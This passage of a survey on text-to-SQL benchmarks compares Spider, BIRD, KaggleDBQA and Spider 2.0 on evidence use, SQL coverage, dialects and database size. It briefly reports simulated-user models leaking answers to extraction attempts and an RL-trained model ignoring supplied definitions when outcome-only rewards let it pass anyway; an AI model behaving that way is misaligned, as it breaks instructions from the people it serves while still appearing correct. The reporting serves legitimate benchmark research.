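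That rise had a third cause, which Lee and colleagues call adaptation. RAT-SQL links a question to a database partly by matching words, so they appended each column's description to its name. Spider has no such descriptions, so they added artificial ones of the form "the *column* of the *table*" and retrained RAT-SQL on the result. These only repeat what the schema already contains, so a parser could learn to ignore them. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained RAT-SQL on KaggleDBQA's seven other databases, where the descriptions are informative, before giving it the examples from the database under test.

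The full set of results separates the three causes fairly well:

| Version of RAT-SQL | Without examples from the test database | With examples | Gain from examples (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Spider only | 13.56% | 17.96% | 4.40 |
| With descriptions | 12.43% | 17.55% | 5.12 |
| With adaptation | 16.80% | 22.82% | 6.02 |
| With descriptions and adaptation | 18.41% | 26.77% | 8.36 |

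The examples helped in every version. The descriptions slightly lowered the score of a parser that had not been adapted, but raised it by 1.61 or 3.95 points after adaptation, so the parser had to learn to use them before they helped. There is no single correct way to divide the total rise of 13.21 points among the kinds of help, because each added more when the others were present.

For example, the parser without descriptions tried to add up whole rows when asked for the total area burned by wildfires. With descriptions, it added up `FIRE_SIZE`, whose description mentions acres. When asked how many samples came from other countries, it listed the `country` column until it was given the description of `origin`, which records whether a sample was imported. Some of the benefit may have come from more readable wording. When Lee and colleagues replaced the obscure column names with plain ones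 instead of adding descriptions, the adapted parser scored 25.60%.

These percentages are averages over eight databases with 12 to 34 test questions each, so small differences mean little. The improvement was also uneven, with the score rising from 17.33% to 41.33% on the wildfire database but falling from 16.66% to 13.87% on the soccer database.

Lee and colleagues argue that this setting is closer to deployment than a zero-shot test. A developer building an application on a database can write 10 to 20 example queries in an hour, or write them and adapt the documentation in one or two hours. That is a small part of building the application, so they expect developers to do it if accuracy improves. The argument is good for a database that many people will query for years, but weaker for an analyst who has just downloaded an unfamiliar dataset. The paper's examples may also have been more useful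 than a developer's would be, because they came from the same pool of questions as the test.

### Can a system write its own evidence?

Yun and Lee argue that the databases already contain everything BIRD's evidence supplies except the formulas. For example, the medical database's description file gives the normal range for hematocrit, and the file for the bank accounts explains `POPLATEK TYDNE`. If they are right, a system could look this information up.

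Their system, SEED, picks out the key words of a question and runs small trial queries to see where they occur. For "Fremont", it can check whether the name belongs to a county, a district or a city. A language model then reads the results, the schema and some similar training questions with their BIRD evidence, and writes evidence in the same manner. Yun and Lee gave the generated sentences to existing text-to-SQL systems and measured execution accuracy on the development set:

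| System | No evidence | BIRD's evidence | Generated with GPT-4o | Generated with DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS, version with unit tests | 54.69% | 63.04% | 56.26% | 54.11% |
| CHESS, version with schema selection | 49.61% | 60.43% | 54.82% | 53.65% |
| RSL-SQL | 54.50% | 65.78% | 58.28% | 58.15% |
| CodeS-15B | 44.39% | 55.35% | 56.78% | 57.69% |
| CodeS-7B | 41.92% | 54.76% | 56.52% | 56.58% |
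| DAIL-SQL | 35.46% | 56.32% | 51.63% | 53.19% |

For the two CodeS models, the generated evidence worked better than the annotators' evidence, some of which is missing or wrong. DAIL-SQL recovered up to 85% of what it had lost without the annotators' evidence, but RSL-SQL recovered only about a third. In *Companion Agents*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) had a model study each database in advance and store what it found. RSL-SQL then recovered 4.49 of the 12.71 points that the annotators' evidence had added, also about a third. Database codes remained a problem. In one failure, the generated evidence described how to compare two types of school district but left out that the database records them as 52 and 54.

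DIVER, built by Nan and colleagues, generates evidence by examining the database over several rounds. It generates a guess, checks it with a tool such as one that lists a column's distinct values, and revises it. This can connect "state special school" to the stored value `SSS`, which a search for similar words would miss. The evidence raised GPT-4o's score on BIRD from 32.14% to 42.96%. When Nan and colleagues used DIVER with DIN-SQL, a prompting method that ran on GPT-4o, execution accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.3% on Spider-DK, where the altered questions need some common knowledge. On ordinary Spider, where there is little knowledge to add, it fell from 82.9% to 79.4%.

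These experiments change how to interpret scores "without evidence", because part of the loss comes from systems that didn't read the files and values available to them. Better software can recover that part. The generated evidence isn't fully independent of BIRD's annotators, though, because SEED learned from examples of their work.

Even the wording of the evidence affects the score. SEED's sentences often included advice on joining tables, unlike BIRD's. When Yun and Lee removed this advice, CHESS with unit tests rose from 54.11% to 55.48%, while CodeS-15B fell from 57.69% to 56.39%. They concluded that the designers of CHESS had tuned its prompts to BIRD's style of evidence.

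### Recalling, using, finding and asking

A model may already know what an undefined term means, or it may be given the definition. Otherwise it has to find the definition in a larger body of material or ask the user. A good score on one of these tasks doesn't guarantee a good score on another.

Spider-DK isolates recall fairly well, because its questions depend on common knowledge and come with no documentation. BIRD without evidence tests recall together with the ability to search the database. BIRD with evidence tests whether a model can use a sentence someone else chose.

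Finding the right passage is harder to test, because a benchmark that attaches the relevant text to each task removes the need to search for it. Spider 2.0 does this for its 82 tasks with documents. Its data-transformation projects do require a search, and the model that never opened `mrr.md` failed at that stage. EntSQL, with its long company documents, tests the ability to search more directly.

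*BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead embeds the knowledge in old queries. A model answering a question about European football can learn from them that the "2016 season" appears in the data as `2015/2016`. The benchmark has 1,393 tasks, each drawing on an average of 5.3 fragments of earlier queries. Without retrieved queries, five general models scored 16% to 34%, compared with 35% to 52% on BIRD's development set. Missing knowledge isn't the only reason for the lower scores, since the new gold queries are also 3.4 times as long.

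Zhou and colleagues built a search tool that found 83% of the knowledge needed, but only 36% of what it returned was relevant. With this tool, DAIL-SQL's score rose from 40.78% to 51.33%, while OpenSearch-SQL's rose only from 59.15% to 60.95%. In one failure, the tool returned 14 candidates that included everything needed. The question was about the strongest superheroes, and several were tied, but the model copied a pattern that returns a single row.

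*BIRD-INTERACT* tests whether a model can get missing information by questioning a simulated user. It removes entries from the knowledge base or cuts out the middle of a chain of definitions. In one task, the phrase "urgent care" depends on a score called AVS, whose entry has been removed. Other gaps come from vague wording, and each task has about four gaps in total. In the conversational setting, the model may ask three more questions than there are planted gaps.

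A language model plays the user, which creates a new risk that it will reveal the answer. Ordinary simulated users responded inappropriately to as many as 67.4% of the questions they should have refused, such as attempts to extract the answer. The benchmark's simulator therefore classifies each question before replying, which cut that rate to as little as 2.7%.

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 16.33% of the tasks in the conversational setting and GPT-5 completed 8.67%. When models could decide for themselves when to search the database, read the knowledge base or ask the user, GPT-5 did best, with 17.00%. Each task includes a follow-up question, so these figures reflect more than the ability to ask. But GPT-5 improved significantly when it received the clarifications that Qwen3-Coder or o3-mini had obtained from the user, so it could write many of the queries but had failed to get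 the information it needed.

### Rewards that don't require the evidence

A model can also have the sentence it needs in its prompt and not follow it. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports this in models trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. In text-to-SQL, the usual reward is the query's execution score, 1 or 0.

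Zhu and Choi trained Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model, with this reward and examined 33 of its failures on BIRD questions. In 8 of them, the query followed a plausible interpretation that the evidence was meant to rule out. For a question about the percentage of sodium-free recipes, the evidence defined these as recipes with `sodium = 0`, but the model wrote `sodium < 5`. US food-labelling rules allow "sodium-free" on products with less than 5 milligrams of sodium per serving, so the model may have used a definition it had already learned instead of the one in the evidence.

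The reward can't correct this habit reliably. If no recipe in the database had a sodium value between 0 and 5, both conditions would return the same percentage and receive the same reward. More generally, whenever a model's own assumption leads to the recorded result, ignoring the evidence doesn't lower its reward.

Zhu and Choi therefore added a reward for turning each piece of evidence into a requirement for the query and checking the query against each requirement before answering. After this change, only 1 of 23 failures came from ignoring the evidence.

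This was a small pilot that compared two trained models, so it is stronger evidence that rewarding only results fails to make a model use supplied knowledge than that such training causes the problem. Still, it exposes a weakness in using BIRD's setting with evidence to test whether a model follows instructions. When the evidence matches what the model would have assumed anyway, a right answer doesn't show that the model used the evidence. To test whether a model follows an unusual definition of "active customer", a company would need questions on which that definition and the common one give different results.

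## Which SQL clauses, sub-queries and built-in functions does each benchmark exercise?

The benchmarks differ greatly in how much SQL their questions require. The stadium database can show the range if its `concert` table records each concert's full date instead of the year, and also its revenue. Both new columns hold text, as does the salary column in one BIRD database, where the values begin with "US$".

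| concert_id | stadium_id | title | held_on | takings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Spring Gala | 2014-04-12 | US$90,000 |
| 2 | 2 | Jazz Night | 2014-09-03 | US$240,000 |
| 3 | 2 | Folk Day | 2015-06-20 | US$180,000 |
| 4 | 3 | Brass Night | 2015-10-02 | US$60,000 |

### Four queries, from WikiSQL to Spider 2.0

A WikiSQL query selects one column from one table, may apply an aggregate to it, and may filter the rows with `WHERE` conditions. An aggregate is a function that turns many rows into one value, such as a count or a maximum. "How many stadiums hold more than 10,000 people?" fits this form:

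```sql
SELECT COUNT(name)
FROM stadium
WHERE capacity > 10000
```

`FROM` names the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows with a capacity above 10,000, and `COUNT` counts the remaining names, which gives 2.

Spider's queries can combine several tables and nest one query inside another. Take the question "How many concerts has each stadium of above-average capacity held?":

```sql
SELECT stadium.name, COUNT(*)
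FROM concert JOIN stadium
  ON concert.stadium_id = stadium.stadium_id
WHERE stadium.capacity >
  (SELECT AVG(capacity) FROM stadium)
GROUP BY stadium.name
```

The sub-query in brackets calculates the average capacity, which is about 16,667. After the join, the `WHERE` drops concerts at stadiums with a capacity below that average. `GROUP BY` puts the remaining rows into one group per stadium, and `COUNT(*)` counts the rows in each group. The result is Harbour Park with 2 concerts.

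BIRD's queries often have to repair the data before they can use it. "What were the average takings of concerts in 2014?" looks simpler than the last question, but its query needs four built-in functions besides the average:

```sql
SELECT AVG(CAST(REPLACE(SUBSTR(takings, 4), ',', '') AS REAL))
FROM concert
WHERE STRFTIME('%Y', held_on) = '2014'
```

`STRFTIME` extracts the year from the date. `SUBSTR` keeps the text from the fourth character on, which removes "US$", and `REPLACE` deletes the comma. `CAST` turns the result into a number that `AVG` can average, and the answer is 165,000. If a model left these steps out, SQLite, the small database system that BIRD runs on, would treat "US$90,000" as 0 without reporting an error. If the model removed "US$" but not the comma, SQLite would convert "90,000" to 90.

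Some queries in BIRD and Spider 2.0 use window functions, which calculate a value for each row from a set of related rows. A Spider 2.0 query might combine one with an intermediate result to answer "How do each concert's takings compare with those of the first concert at the same stadium?":

```sql
WITH cleaned AS (
  SELECT stadium_id, title, held_on,
    CAST(REPLACE(SUBSTR(takings, 4), ',', '') AS REAL) AS amount
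  FROM concert
)
SELECT title,
  amount / FIRST_VALUE(amount)
    OVER (PARTITION BY stadium_id ORDER BY held_on) AS ratio
FROM cleaned
```

`WITH` stores an intermediate result under the name `cleaned`, and `AS` names the new columns. `OVER` marks the window function. `PARTITION BY` divides the concerts by stadium, `ORDER BY` sorts each stadium's concerts by date, and `FIRST_VALUE` takes the amount from the earliest concert. Unlike `GROUP BY`, the window function keeps all four rows. Folk Day gets a ratio of 0.75 and the other three concerts get 1, since each was the first at its stadium.

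Real Spider 2.0 queries are much longer. Lei and colleagues print one of median length that groups an online shop's customers by the month of their first order in 2020, then calculates what share of the January group ordered again in each later month. The query has four named intermediate results and uses `FIRST_VALUE` twice.

### Spider's required clauses

Yu and colleagues did not leave the mix of queries to chance. For every database, the annotators had to write queries that together covered a fixed list of SQL components, and reviewers checked that none was missing. The list includes joins, nested queries, `GROUP BY`, a `SELECT` with several columns and aggregates, and a `WHERE` with conditions linked by `AND` or `OR`. The other required components are:

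| Component | What it does | A question that could call for it |
|---|---|---|
| `HAVING` | Filters groups after `GROUP BY` | Which stadiums have held at least two concerts? |
| `ORDER BY` with `LIMIT` | Sorts the rows and keeps the first few | What are the two largest stadiums? |
| `UNION` | Combines the results of two queries | Which stadiums are large or held a concert in 2014? |
| `INTERSECT` | Keeps what two results have in common | Which stadiums held concerts in both 2014 and 2015? |
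| `EXCEPT` | Removes one result from another | Which stadiums held no concert in 2014? |
| `NOT IN` | Keeps values that are absent from a list or sub-query | The same question as for `EXCEPT` |
| `EXISTS` | Checks whether a sub-query returns any row | Which stadiums have ever held a concert? |
| `LIKE` | Matches a pattern in text | Which concerts have "Night" in the title? |

Yu and colleagues count 1,491 queries in Spider with `GROUP BY`, 1,335 with `ORDER BY`, 844 with nesting and 388 with `HAVING`. WikiSQL has no queries with any of these features, although it has 77,840 distinct queries and Spider has only 5,693. If the counts refer to Spider's distinct queries, about 26% of them use `GROUP BY` and about 15% contain a nested query.

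Nested queries were already common in GeoQuery, an older geography dataset. They make up 167 of its 247 distinct queries, a far higher share than in Spider. But all of GeoQuery's questions are about one database. Spider was the first large dataset to test nesting and grouping on databases that a parser had not seen in training.

The list guarantees coverage, but how often each SQL feature appears in Spider therefore reflects the annotators' instructions. A database gets a question for `INTERSECT` because the instructions require one, whether or not its users would ask it. The list also contains no built-in functions apart from the aggregates, and no arithmetic, since Yu and colleagues excluded questions that need calculations.

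They also sorted the queries into four difficulty levels by counting components, selected columns and conditions:

| Level | Example question, shortened | What the gold query contains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | How many cars have more than 4 cylinders? | One table, `COUNT`, one condition |
| Medium | How many concerts are there for each stadium? | A join and `GROUP BY` |
| Hard | Which European countries have at least 3 car manufacturers? | Two joins, `WHERE`, `GROUP BY`, `HAVING` |
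| Extra hard | What is the average life expectancy where English is not an official language? | `NOT IN` with a sub-query that contains a join and two conditions |

A query with `EXCEPT` or a nested query counts as hard, and further additions make it extra hard. The parsers of 2018 were less accurate at each harder level. On unfamiliar databases, SQLNet scored 12.6% exact match on medium questions, 6.6% on hard ones and 1.3% on extra hard ones. Accuracy fell partly because SQLNet and TypeSQL filled in fixed query patterns that could not express nesting, `EXCEPT` or `INTERSECT`.

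The levels describe only the SQL. A question with a simple query may still be hard if its wording is vague or the right column has an obscure name. Li and colleagues therefore had BIRD's annotators rate each item from 1 to 3 on four scales: how hard the question is to understand, how much outside knowledge it needs, how complex the data is and how complex the SQL is. Experts turned the ratings into three levels. Li and colleagues report that 30% of questions are simple, 60% moderate and 10% challenging, but they seem to have swapped the first two figures. ChatGPT with evidence scored 45.44%, 26.14% and 19.01% on the three levels of the development set, which fits its overall score of 37.22% only if about 60% of the questions were simple.

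### The questions that KaggleDBQA left out

Lee and colleagues gave their annotators no list of clauses. They simply asked for questions that someone might want answered from the data. The resulting 400 questions are a rough sample of what people ask when nobody steers them towards particular clauses:

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or percentage | 51 | Has there been a recent surge in violent crime in Manchester? |
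| Time-related | 46 | Which of three parts of the day has the most crime per hour? |
| Not expressible in SQL | 31 | Which states' average scores changed most, in percent, over the last few years? |
| Expressible in SQL | 272 | Which area had the most bicycle thefts this month? |

Only the last group counts towards the official score. Lee and colleagues kept the other 128 questions, about a third of the total, in the published dataset but excluded them from the evaluation. They explained that some of the excluded types do not appear in Spider's training data, so parsers trained on Spider had particular difficulty with them. The original questions were realistic, but the team narrowed the evaluation set to suit the parsers of 2021.

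This matters for SQL coverage because questions about percentages need arithmetic and questions about times of day usually need date functions. BIRD included both kinds two years later. The obstacle in the example labelled "not expressible in SQL" is its vague wording, since SQL can calculate a percentage change in average scores once somebody has decided how many years "the last few" are.

Lee and colleagues applied Spider's difficulty levels, which are based on counting clauses, to the 272 remaining questions and found significantly more hard and extra hard queries than in Spider's development set. But by Lei and colleagues' count, KaggleDBQA's gold queries are shorter, with an average of 13.8 tokens (words and symbols) against Spider's 18.5. Three of KaggleDBQA's eight databases have only one table, so queries on them need no joins between tables, which may explain some of the difference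 in length.

### What counts as a built-in function?

Lei and colleagues also counted the functions in each benchmark's gold queries. Their comparison includes SEDE, a 2021 dataset of queries that users of the Stack Exchange websites had written for their own purposes:

| Benchmark | Tokens per gold query | Functions per gold query |
|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Spider | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| KaggleDBQA | 13.8 | 0.0 |
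| BIRD | 30.9 | 0.4 |
| SEDE | 46.9 | 1.4 |
| Spider 2.0-Lite | 144.5 | 6.5 |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 161.8 | 6.8 |
| Spider 2.0 | 148.3 | 7.1 |

These averages appear to leave out basic aggregates such as `COUNT`. BIRD introduced functions into a large cross-domain benchmark, but its average of 0.4 per query means that at most 40% of its queries contain a counted function, and fewer if some contain several.

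An appendix to the BIRD paper lists five categories of function, with one example of each:

- **Window functions**, which use `OVER`.
- **Date functions**, such as `JULIANDAY`, which turns a date into a running count of days so that a query can subtract one date from another.
- **Conversion functions**, such as `CAST`.
- **Mathematical functions**, such as `ROUND`.
- **String functions**, such as `SUBSTR`.

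A second list in the same appendix sorts BIRD's keywords and labels `ABS`, `LENGTH`, `STRFTIME`, `JULIANDAY`, `NOW`, `CAST`, `SUBSTR` and `INSTR` as "scalar", meaning that they work on one value at a time. It groups `ROUND` with the aggregates, although rounding also works on one value at a time, and `IIF`, which chooses between two values, with `SELECT` and `WHERE`. Counting functions from this list would give a lower total than counting them from the five categories.

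A BIRD query shows why these functions matter. To find the percentage of highly rated posts that belong to elderly users, the gold query gives each post a 1 if its owner is over 65 and a 0 otherwise, adds these up, multiplies by 100 and divides by the number of posts. It also converts the sum with `CAST`, because SQLite drops the decimals when it divides one whole number by another. A model that sets up the percentage correctly but omits this conversion will get, for example, 33 instead of 33.3.

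Date functions can also cause a model's answer to differ from the gold answer. For a question about patients' ages, the gold query subtracts the year of birth from the current year. A model that used `JULIANDAY` to calculate ages to the day would get a different answer for anyone whose birthday is still to come this year, and would fail the item even though its query is more precise.

For Spider 2.0, the average also depends on whether repeated calls to the same function are counted separately. The query about the online shop's customers makes eight function calls besides `COUNT`, but uses only four different functions: `DATE`, `DATE_TRUNC`, `DATE_DIFF` and `FIRST_VALUE`. Lei and colleagues say in their text that 85.98% of queries use functions, but their table of statistics gives 474 of 632 tasks, or 75%. Much of the gap disappears if the higher figure refers only to the 547 tasks built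 around a single SQL query, since 474 is 86.7% of 547.

The gap between 0.4 and 7.1 is too large for such details to explain, but part of it comes from deliberate selection. Lei and colleagues accepted only source queries of more than 50 tokens, so Spider 2.0 includes almost none of the short requests that companies also make. Its difficulty levels depend on length alone, and an "easy" query, defined as one with fewer than 80 tokens, may be four times as long as Spider's average query.

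### Profiling a whole set of queries

Averages for a few clauses or functions give a patchy picture. Mitsopoulou and Koutrika (2025), in a paper for the EDBT database conference, proposed a standard way to describe the queries in a dataset. They record five things:

1. **Structural variety:** which combination of clauses each query has, including set operators such as `UNION` and nesting.
2. **Operator variety:** which types of operator it combines. They distinguish eight types: aggregates, comparisons, logical operators, arithmetic, membership (`IN`), joins, `LIKE` and tests for missing values.
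3. **Operator usage:** how many operators it has.
4. **Schema usage:** how many tables and columns it mentions.
5. **Content usage:** how many stored values it mentions.

They report the percentage of queries with each combination or number instead of one average. This makes it clear when nearly all of a dataset's queries have the same form, even if the dataset contains at least one example of everything.

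The great majority of queries in the datasets examined consisted only of `SELECT`, `FROM` and `WHERE`. Spider and KaggleDBQA were among the most structurally varied, and BIRD had an unusually large share of queries outside the nine most common structures. But arithmetic, `IN` and `LIKE` were rare or absent in most datasets, and Spider and BIRD were among those with the fewest operators per query. Most queries mentioned fewer than five tables and at most ten columns. Queries in ATIS, an old dataset about air travel, had two to three times as many values as those in the other datasets because its questions combine many conditions.

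None of the method's eight operator types covers built-in functions, which is where BIRD and Spider 2.0 differ most from the other benchmarks. The WikiSQL and BIRD examples above would get the same structure (`SELECT`, `FROM`, `WHERE`) and the same operator types (one aggregate and one comparison). The profile would omit the four functions that make the BIRD example harder.

Mitsopoulou and Koutrika also used these categories to examine the errors of several systems on Spider, including versions of T5 and DIN-SQL, which ran on GPT-4. For each wrong query, they measured how far its structure, operators and "variables" (tables, columns and values) overlapped with those of the gold query. In every system, variables caused the most mistakes, followed by operators. Structural errors were comparatively few. Most of these systems could therefore arrange the clauses roughly correctly but filled in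 the wrong columns or values. If so, a benchmark with more clauses does not necessarily test the skills where models make the most mistakes.

Their analysis also found a flaw in the official program that calculates exact match for Spider. The program ignores the condition after `ON` in a join, even though `JOIN` is on Spider's list of required components. A query that links authors to actors by name therefore gets full marks even if the gold query links them by identification number.

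### One question, several queries

All these counts describe the query that an annotator happened to write, and a model may solve the problem in another way. Take the question "What was the latest concert at each stadium?" One solution uses a sub-query:

```sql
SELECT title
FROM concert AS c
WHERE held_on =
  (SELECT MAX(held_on) FROM concert
   WHERE stadium_id = c.stadium_id)
```

For each concert, the sub-query finds the latest date at the same stadium, and the outer query keeps the concert if its date matches. A join can do the same job:

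```sql
SELECT a.title
FROM concert AS a LEFT JOIN concert AS b
  ON b.stadium_id = a.stadium_id
  AND b.held_on > a.held_on
WHERE b.concert_id IS NULL
```

This pairs each concert with any later one at the same stadium. A `LEFT JOIN` keeps a concert even if it has no partner, and the `WHERE` then selects exactly those concerts, because a concert with no later one must be the latest. A window function offers another route:

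```sql
WITH ranked AS (
  SELECT title, RANK() OVER
    (PARTITION BY stadium_id ORDER BY held_on DESC) AS place
  FROM concert
)
SELECT title FROM ranked WHERE place = 1
```

`RANK` numbers each stadium's concerts from latest to earliest, and the last line keeps those ranked first. All three queries return Spring Gala, Folk Day and Brass Night. If an annotator chose the sub-query, the benchmark's count of nested queries would rise by one. Choosing `RANK` would instead add one to its count of functions, though the question and most of the reasoning needed to answer it would be the same.

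Benchmarks differ in how they choose between equivalent queries. Yu and colleagues told Spider's annotators to use the same pattern each time, so that similar questions would have similar answers for parsers to learn from. In BIRD, experts compared the queries of two annotators and favoured the more efficient one, so whether a gold query contains a sub-query can depend on speed. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, about users in Vienna who had earned a certain badge, replacing an `IN` sub-query with a join cut the running time by 99.92%.

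Execution accuracy makes the problem worse for anyone testing a specific skill, because it accepts any query that returns the right result. A feature of the gold query is therefore good evidence of a required skill only if the question can't easily be answered without it. A model could answer many of Spider's 844 nested questions without writing a nested query. The year in the BIRD example doesn't require a date function, since `held_on LIKE '2014%'` selects the same concerts. Removing "US$" and the comma is harder to avoid, because the text must be converted to a number before it can be averaged.

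Comparing structures directly has the opposite weakness. Mitsopoulou and Koutrika acknowledge that their own measures would penalize a correct query written differently from the reference query, and suggest applying them only to predictions that have already failed on execution. They also found that DIN-SQL scored much higher on execution than on exact match, perhaps because it wrote more of these equivalent queries than the other systems did.

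Which system does best still depends partly on the SQL features a query needs. In *The Dawn of Natural Language to SQL*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) filtered Spider's development set by the features of the gold queries. On questions whose queries had joins, the best system was RESDSQL-3B + NatSQL, a smaller model trained specially for the task, which beat every method based on a large language model. On questions with nested queries, the large models generally did better. The overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many questions of each kind the annotators wrote. The systems tested are now out of date, but scoring each kind of query separately works for any system.

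### The same question in another dialect

A query that is right in one database system may fail in another. To extract the year from a date, SQLite has `STRFTIME`, MySQL has `DATE_FORMAT` and Oracle has `TO_CHAR`. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dial*, give three examples of what goes wrong:

- A system asked for the ten best-paid employees in Oracle ended its query with `LIMIT 10`, which works in MySQL. Oracle rejected it, because it expects `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`.
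- Another query joined first, middle and last names with one call to `CONCAT`. MySQL accepts any number of pieces, but Oracle accepts only two.
- A third query listed distinct publications in order of their number of papers. SQLite allows this, but PostgreSQL requires anything used for sorting to appear in the `SELECT` clause as well when the query asks for distinct rows.

These queries produce error messages, but other differences can change the answer without warning. Some systems put missing values first when they sort and others put them last, which can change the answer to a "top five" question. Functions with similar purposes can also count differently. According to a manual page that Lei and colleagues collected, the `datediff` function in DuckDB, another database system, finds 2 months between 15 September and 14 November 1992 because it counts the month boundaries crossed. MySQL's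 `TIMESTAMPDIFF` would return 1 because it counts complete months.

Spider and BIRD are written for SQLite, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a model writes other dialects. Spider 2.0 covers six dialects, with 214 tasks on BigQuery, 198 on Snowflake, 135 on SQLite, 68 on DuckDB, 10 on PostgreSQL and 7 on ClickHouse. But each task normally comes in only one dialect, with its own database and question. If a model does worse on the Snowflake tasks than on the SQLite tasks, the cause may be the dialect or larger databases.

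Separating the two requires testing the same question in several SQL dialects. BIRD Mini-Dev has 500 BIRD questions on 11 databases, with gold queries for SQLite, MySQL and PostgreSQL. Zhang and colleagues built a larger test, DS-NL2SQL, with 2,218 questions on 796 databases in six database systems. They took questions from Spider, BIRD and four other datasets and used the program SQLGlot to translate the gold queries from SQLite. They then ran each query on all six systems and discarded any that worked unchanged on all of them. Finally, they checked that the translations returned equivalent results and corrected SQLGlot's errors by hand.

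DS-NL2SQL therefore contains only questions on which dialect makes a difference. Zhang and colleagues also gave every system the right tables and columns, so that failures in schema linking would not obscure the dialect errors. They compared several existing methods with Dial, their own system, which plans the query in ordinary language, looks up the functions of the target dialect in a knowledge base drawn from official manuals, and repairs the query if it fails to run. These are execution accuracies:

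| Method | SQLite | PostgreSQL | MySQL | SQL Server | DuckDB | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExeSQL, trained on MySQL | 26.96% | 26.65% | 26.69% | 18.26% | 27.23% | 3.74% |
| DIN-SQL | 44.27% | 37.83% | 29.13% | 40.08% | 36.93% | 39.13% |
| Agentar-Scale-SQL | 50.36% | 41.25% | 37.96% | 31.70% | 44.23% | 42.25% |
| Agentar-Scale-SQL, translated by SQLGlot | 50.36% | 42.61% | 47.57% | 42.52% | 43.15% | 43.55% |
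| Dial | 59.00% | 53.33% | 55.87% | 51.71% | 57.94% | 53.42% |

SQL dialect affects how well models perform. Agentar-Scale-SQL scored almost 19 points lower on SQL Server than on SQLite, and it recovered more than half of that loss when it wrote SQLite queries and SQLGlot translated them. ExeSQL is a small model trained on one dialect, and only 5.5% of its queries ran on Oracle.

But dialect can't be the main reason for the low scores. On every system, at least 98% of Dial's queries ran, but more than 40% returned the wrong result. Dial answered 48.39% of the questions correctly on all six systems, only slightly below the 51.71% it answered correctly on SQL Server, its worst system. The questions it got right on SQL Server were therefore almost always right on the other systems too, and most of its failures came from something other than the dialect. Zhang and colleagues point to ambiguous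 questions, rigid requirements for the form of the answer, and gold queries that contain identification numbers a model has no way to know. Their results suggest that a model that has learned a dialect's syntax will still make most of the same errors, even when it is given the right tables and columns.

### Functions that call a language model

The newest functions in SQL go beyond dates and text. Snowflake, BigQuery and Databricks now let a query call a language model on each row, for example to sort customer reviews into complaints about shipping, quality or price. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spider 2.0-AIFunc*, built a benchmark of 465 tasks on 125 databases for the six functions of this kind that Snowflake offered:

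| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `AI_CLASSIFY` | Assigns text to one of several given categories |
| `AI_FILTER` | Keeps rows whose content meets a condition stated in words |
| `AI_SENTIMENT` | Judges whether text is positive or negative |
| `AI_SIMILARITY` | Measures how close two pieces of content are in meaning |
| `AI_EXTRACT` | Pulls specified facts out of text |
| `AI_AGG` | Summarizes or combines text from many rows |

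The team had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite tasks from the Snow version of Spider 2.0 so that each needed one or more of these functions. When the model could choose the functions freely, it used `AI_CLASSIFY` in 78.6% of the tasks and `AI_SENTIMENT` in 0.2%. The team therefore ran a second round in which the model had to favour the less-used functions, much as Yu and colleagues had required Spider's annotators to cover a list of clauses. Two thirds of the final tasks combine two of the functions, and the gold queries average 65 lines.

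The function's answer comes from a language model that Snowflake may replace at any time, so Liu and colleagues run the gold query and the predicted query in the same period and compare the results, rather than reusing stored gold results. Before release, they executed every gold query at least 65 times and removed tasks whose results remained unstable.

They tested ten models from late 2025 and early 2026. Each received documentation for the functions and could explore the database and run trial queries:

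| Model | Execution accuracy | Queries that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.1% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.9% | 90.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.0% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.6% | 97.2% |
| GLM-5 | 52.9% | 94.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.9% | 96.1% |

Liu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had all failed. In 57% of them a model had chosen the wrong table or column, and in 47% it had missed or misstated a filter. The three models almost never misused the new AI functions in these tasks. Such misuse was common only among the open-weight models, where it appeared in about a third of the sampled tasks that all three strong models had solved.

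However, the benchmark makes the functions easier to use than they would be at work. To give each task one right answer, the instructions indicate which AI function to use and spell out its settings, such as the full list of categories for `AI_CLASSIFY`. If an analyst asked "What are customers complaining about?", the model would have to decide whether it needed an AI function at all and come up with the categories itself.

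## How do database size and granularity change the task and the scoring?

A database can be large because it holds many rows or because its schema has many tables and columns. A log of temperature readings might have three columns and a billion rows, while a newly installed hospital records system might have 2,000 columns and no patient records yet. Tables also differ in their grain, meaning what one row represents, such as an order or one item within an order. A model that ignores the grain can pick the right tables and columns and still write a query that returns the wrong total.

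A benchmark with more rows per database can have fewer tables. Li and colleagues list 280,000 rows per database for KaggleDBQA and 2,000 for Spider, but KaggleDBQA averages 2.3 tables per database and Spider 5.1. A system tested on KaggleDBQA therefore works with far more data but a smaller schema than it would on Spider.

### Averages that depend on two tables

The figure of 280,000 probably has the wrong label. Khosravi Kazazi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Queries*, give the number of rows in each KaggleDBQA table. They used the benchmark to test a system built on GPT-4o, whose answers they judged by hand. Adding up their row counts for each database gives:

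| Database | Tables | Rows | Questions | Accuracy of their system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide tests | 2 | 2,344,098 | 50 | 80.0% |
| US wildfires | 1 | 1,880,465 | 37 | 89.2% |
| Hip-hop downloads | 2 | 237,002 | 41 | 87.8% |
| World soccer | 2 | 207,424 | 18 | 88.9% |
| Baseball history | 5 | 61,414 | 39 | 71.8% |
| School finance and maths scores | 3 | 14,410 | 28 | 64.2% |
| Greater Manchester crime | 1 | 5,000 | 27 | 77.7% |
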